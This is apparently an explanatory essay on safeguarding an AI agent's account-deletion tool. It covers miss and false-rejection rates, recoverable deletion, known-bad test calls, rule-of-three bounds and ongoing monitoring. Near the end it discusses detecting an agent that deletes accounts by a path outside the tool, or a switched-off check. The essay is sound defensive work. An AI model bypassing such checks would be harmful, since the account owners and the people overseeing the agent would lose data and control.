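The tool also rejects 15 of the 980 correct calls. No call was a repeat, so the runs don't show whether the device for repeats works.

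Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because most calls were correct. The tool made the right decision on 982 of the 1,000 calls (98.2%), but a tool with no checks would have been right on 980 (98.0%). The company needs both the miss rate, which is the share of faulty calls that the tool accepts (3 of 20, or 15%), and the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct calls that it rejects (15 of 980, or about 1.5%).

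Factories calculate the same two rates for inspectors. SPC for Excel's *Attribute Gage R&R Studies Part 2* (2010) gives the guidelines of AIAG, a car industry association. A miss rate is acceptable below 2% and unacceptable above 5%, and for false alarms the limits are 5% and 10%. In its example, an inspector named Bob judged 30 parts three times each. He was right in 85 of the 90 judgments, but 2 of his 27 judgments of bad parts were wrong, a miss rate of 7.4%. By these standards the deletion tool rejects few enough correct calls but misses far too many faulty ones. All its misses are of one type, though, so tightening the count or the version tags wouldn't help.

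If releasing a wrongly rejected call takes $5 of someone's time, the 15 false rejections cost $75. The devices stopped 17 errors, so they pay for themselves if those errors would have cost more than about $4.40 each on average. Restoring 40,000 accounts even once would cost far more. The reviewer also has more reason to keep reading rejected calls, since 17 of the 32 are real errors, compared with one in 40.

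The company should still do the calculation separately for each device. Suppose the version tags caused 11 of the 15 false rejections and stopped only the four stale lists. Those rejections would cost $55, or about $14 for each error stopped. If the log shows that a nightly job updates a `last_checked` column in every account, the developer can leave that column out of the version tag. This would remove most of the false rejections while still blocking the deletion of renewed accounts.

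### Making the other three deletions recoverable

The three remaining calls each deleted the wrong 12 accounts, 36 in all. The company could have someone approve every list, but at a minute each, 1,000 lists would take almost 17 hours. At $60 an hour, that would cost $1,000 and catch at most three errors. A person who approves lists all day would probably miss some of them.

An easier option is to reduce the harm a mistake causes. In *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, Grout calls this "preventing the influence of mistakes" and treats it as separate from preventing or detecting them. A car's air bag, for example, reduces injuries without preventing the accident. One way to reduce harm is decoupling, as when a deleted file goes to the recycling bin. Another is to make correction effortless, which Grout considers "nearly as good as not committing errors at all". His example is the undo command.

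The new tool does both. `apply_deletion` only marks the accounts as deleted, so they disappear from the application and nobody can log in to them. A separate job, which the agent can't run, erases them 30 days later. Until then, the team that owns the accounts can restore all 12 with one link. The service emails the link to that team because the user who made the request may have no reason to look at the sales team's accounts.

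If the owners notice 90% of wrong deletions within 30 days, expected permanent losses fall from 3 to 0.3 per 1,000 requests. The miss rate stays at 15%, because the tool still accepts the same faulty calls. A salesperson may still find a demonstration account missing in the middle of a meeting, and restoring it the next day would be too late for that meeting.

The tool still needs the other devices even when deletion is recoverable. If the agent marked all 40,000 accounts as deleted, no customer could log in until someone restored them.

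Chase and Stewart regard backup resources, such as a second pilot or a spare tire, as an expensive alternative to mistake-proofing. They consider backups necessary where an error could cause a major crisis, but mostly unnecessary if a system can avoid mundane errors. Their objection hardly applies to keeping 12 database rows for another month, which costs almost nothing.

The redesign creates some complications for the developer. Queries will still include deleted accounts unless the developer excludes them. A deleted account also keeps its email address, so a tester who tries to register the same address may get an error. If deletion triggers an action in another system, such as canceling a subscription, the restore link has to reverse that too. For real customers, the company would also have to check that a 30-day delay complies with its privacy obligations.

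The protection covers only deletion. Grout noted that the recycling bin didn't protect people who saved a new file over an old one. Similarly, a tool that overwrites an account's details needs to keep the old version.

### Testing with known-bad calls

Factory workers test poka-yoke devices by running known-bad parts past them. EASE's *The Importance of Poka Yoke Verification* (2024) calls this the "red rabbit" test and describes a plant that installed a sensor to detect a missing metal clip and checked it on the first day. Operators then found that a foil wrapper stuffed into the fixture made the machine pass every part. Good parts would have passed anyway, so only a part without a clip could reveal the problem.

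The car industry's quality standard, as reproduced in *IATF16949:2016 {10.2.4} Error-proofing* (2024), requires manufacturers to test error-proofing devices with a real or simulated failure, keep records, and have a plan for when a device fails. SMP Automotive's *General Motors Customer Specific Requirements for Suppliers (Tiern)* (2025) requires these tests at least at the start of each shift, unless the control plan specifies otherwise.

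A test of the deletion tool sends calls that the service should reject. The developer writes these calls directly, so the test doesn't need a model.

| Known-bad call | Device under test |
|---|---|
| A plan without `owner_team` | Schema |
| A plan that matches 13 accounts when the request says 12 | Count |
| A staging request sent to the live service | Environment check |
| A plan applied after someone renewed an account | Version tags |
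| A plan applied after 16 minutes | Time limit |
| A second plan applied under a completed request | Limit of one deletion per request |

Each test follows the same steps:

```
for each known-bad call:
    set up the test database
    before = a copy of all accounts
    reply = send the call
    check that reply gives the expected reason
    check that all accounts still match before
```

The last line is essential because a faulty service could delete the accounts and then return an error. All the tests should run on a disposable copy of the system, including the one that sends a staging request to the live service, because a known-bad call does real damage if the device fails. Factories have the same concern about their test parts, which the car standard requires them to identify and control.

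Each call should contain only one error. If a call has the wrong environment and also matches 13 accounts, the environment check will reject it, and the test will pass even if the count is broken. EASE describes this problem for a machine with 12 sensors and suggests testing them in groups to narrow down a fault. Software tests take little enough effort that every device can be tested separately. *R-BED* also recommends running the same test with a control on and off and comparing the results. If the call deletes accounts when the count is off and is rejected when it is on, the count stopped it.

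The developer also needs a set of correct calls to measure false rejections. These should include edge cases, such as a list containing an account with no last login, or a plan that the agent applies after 14 minutes.

Finally, the agent has to try the tool, because direct calls can't show which errors a model makes or how often. Anthropic recommends testing with realistic tasks that may need dozens of tool calls, and it lists simple requests, such as finding one customer's cancellation request, as weaker tasks. "Clear out the old QA logins before Thursday's audit" is closer to what a user would write than "Plan a deletion for team qa before 2026-12-01", which would be too easy. Anthropic also set some tasks aside while improving its own tools, so that it could check whether the changes helped on tasks it hadn't used to design them.

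### What 300 trials without a miss can prove

A test with no misses doesn't mean that the miss rate is zero. If the true rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It overstates the bound when *n* is small.

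| Known-bad calls, all stopped | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 17 | 18% | 16% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The 1,000 runs are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because they included only five calls that the environment check should have stopped. The check stopped all five, but one that misses 45% of such calls would still stop all five one time in 20.

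The rule gives an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it, and a system whose true rate is well below the limit a test can establish will probably pass that test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates this for tests that try to make a model produce harmful output. A model that produced harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would produce none in a test of 313 prompts 73.1% of the time.

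The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for side effects in groups of patients. If a developer divides 300 known-bad calls equally among five types of error, each type gets 60 trials and a bound of about 5%. A bound of 1% for every type would take 1,500 calls.

Those calls have to differ. The count check is ordinary code, so 300 identical calls under the same conditions would all get the same answer and amount to one trial. The developer should vary the team, the date, the number of matches and the state of the accounts. Unlike the count check, a model that reviews lists may contradict itself, as the human inspector Bob did on 5 of his 30 parts. Repeating a call can measure that inconsistency, but it doesn't show how the model would handle other lists.

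False acceptances and false rejections need separate bounds too. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a test of checks in agent harnesses with 209 defective variants and 62 acceptable ones, in which the checks made no wrong decisions. Using a slightly different formula, it puts the upper bounds at 1.8% for false acceptances and 5.8% for false rejections. An earlier version reported 1.4% for false acceptances because it divided by all 271 variants, but acceptable variants can't be falsely accepted, so they provide no evidence about that rate.

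Even a low miss rate lets errors through when there are many requests. Suppose a test of 300 varied calls shows that the devices fail to catch at most 1% of missing filters, wrong environments and stale lists. At 17 such errors per 1,000 requests, up to 17 would get through in 100,000 requests. In those same requests, the agent would pick the wrong accounts 300 times. Testing with 3,000 calls could lower the limit of 17 to about two, but the company would gain more by reducing the number of wrong account choices, for example by having the user choose the team on the form.

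### When seeded errors differ from real ones

The rule of three assumes that test calls resemble the calls the tool will receive. Seeded errors, which a developer plants on purpose, often don't resemble real ones. The developer can seed only the errors they have thought of, and these tend to be the ones the devices were built to stop. For example, a developer who forgot that staging has its own account numbers wouldn't write a test for it. Seeded errors are also usually simple, whereas a real agent might combine a plausible but wrong date with a list from the day before.

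Drug manufacturers have a similar problem when they test cameras that inspect vials. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* explains that a learned inspection system may detect signs of how an artificial defect was made instead of the defect itself. For example, a plaster imitation of a freeze-dried drug is matt, while the real product has reflective crystals. Rule-based systems are less prone to this because they measure simple features such as size and contrast.

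The same distinction probably applies to agents' tools. A count check depends only on the number of matches, so it works the same way on seeded and real errors. A model that reviews deletion lists might catch seeded errors because the accounts have names such as "wrong_account_3", but miss a real error in which every account looks normal.

Tests are better when they draw on recorded errors. *Annex 1 Manufacture of sterile medicinal products* (2023), from PIC/S, an international group of medicine inspectorates, requires manufacturers to keep a "defect library" of all known types of defect. It also requires them to test automated inspection with representative defects before start-up and at intervals during each batch. The company can build its own library from faulty calls in its log, including the three that the tool missed. It can also make more test cases by taking correct calls from the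 log and changing one thing in each, such as the team. *Bounded Loops* used both mechanical and hand-written changes, and warns that a single rate for the two combines different kinds of sample.

Even real calls can mislead if someone has already filtered them. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers agents that are allowed to act without review after ten approved actions in a row. Ten successes are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 25.9%. And if the reviewer was catching the bad actions, a run of approved ones is evidence about the reviewer rather than the agent. So the company shouldn't drop the preview just because the lists people approved have all been right.

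### Keeping the devices working

A device that passed its tests can stop working later, so the tool should log each rejection with the rule, the arguments, the model's version, and what the agent did next. It's also worth reading a sample of accepted calls, because some problems don't cause rejections. For example, Anthropic's developers noticed that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its web searches, which made the results worse. No device would have rejected those searches, and the developers corrected the problem by improving the tool's description.

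PIC/S also requires manufacturers to track how many items their inspections reject. The deletion tool rejects about 32 calls per 1,000. If the company handles 1,000 requests a week, chance alone would rarely take the weekly number of rejections outside 15 to 49, the limits an np-chart would set.

A fall to five could mean that the agent has improved, that someone has switched off the device, or that agents are deleting accounts by another path. A known-bad call will show whether the device still works. The company can look for another path by comparing the database's record of deletions with the tool's log. If the database recorded 60 deletions in a week and the tool logged 48, something else deleted 12 accounts.

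The company also needs a plan for when a device fails a test. It should stop deletions and review those made since the last successful test. Recoverable deletion makes this review much more useful, because the company can still restore all the deleted accounts if it tests at least every few days. With monthly tests, some would be permanently deleted before the review.

General Motors' suppliers have to list all their error-proofing devices and identify which ones people may bypass, taking safety and severity into account. For the deletion tool, a reviewer who has read the list might be allowed to release a call that was rejected because of its count. Nobody should be able to release a call aimed at the wrong environment, because filing a new request takes a minute.

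The guidance on inspecting vials distinguishes a quick check that the equipment works from a full test of what it can detect. It suggests repeating the quick check after maintenance, after a restart following a crash, or when performance seems to have drifted. The company could send one known-bad call per device every day, and all 300 whenever it changes the tool's code, its schema or the database. Renaming the `is_test` column, for instance, could make the service reject every call, and a bad fix to the query could then make it select customers' accounts.

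The company should repeat the agent's tasks with each new model, because a new model changes the errors that reach the service. Suppose a better model makes only six faulty calls in 1,000 requests: one missing filter, one wrong environment, one stale list, and the same three wrong selections. The miss rate rises from 15% to 50%, although every device works as before. The company should instead compare the escape rate, a term used in the statistics program JMP (2026) for the probability that a bad item is both produced and missed. That rate is still 3 in 1,000, so the devices have fewer faulty calls to catch, but the number of wrong deletions hasn't fallen.
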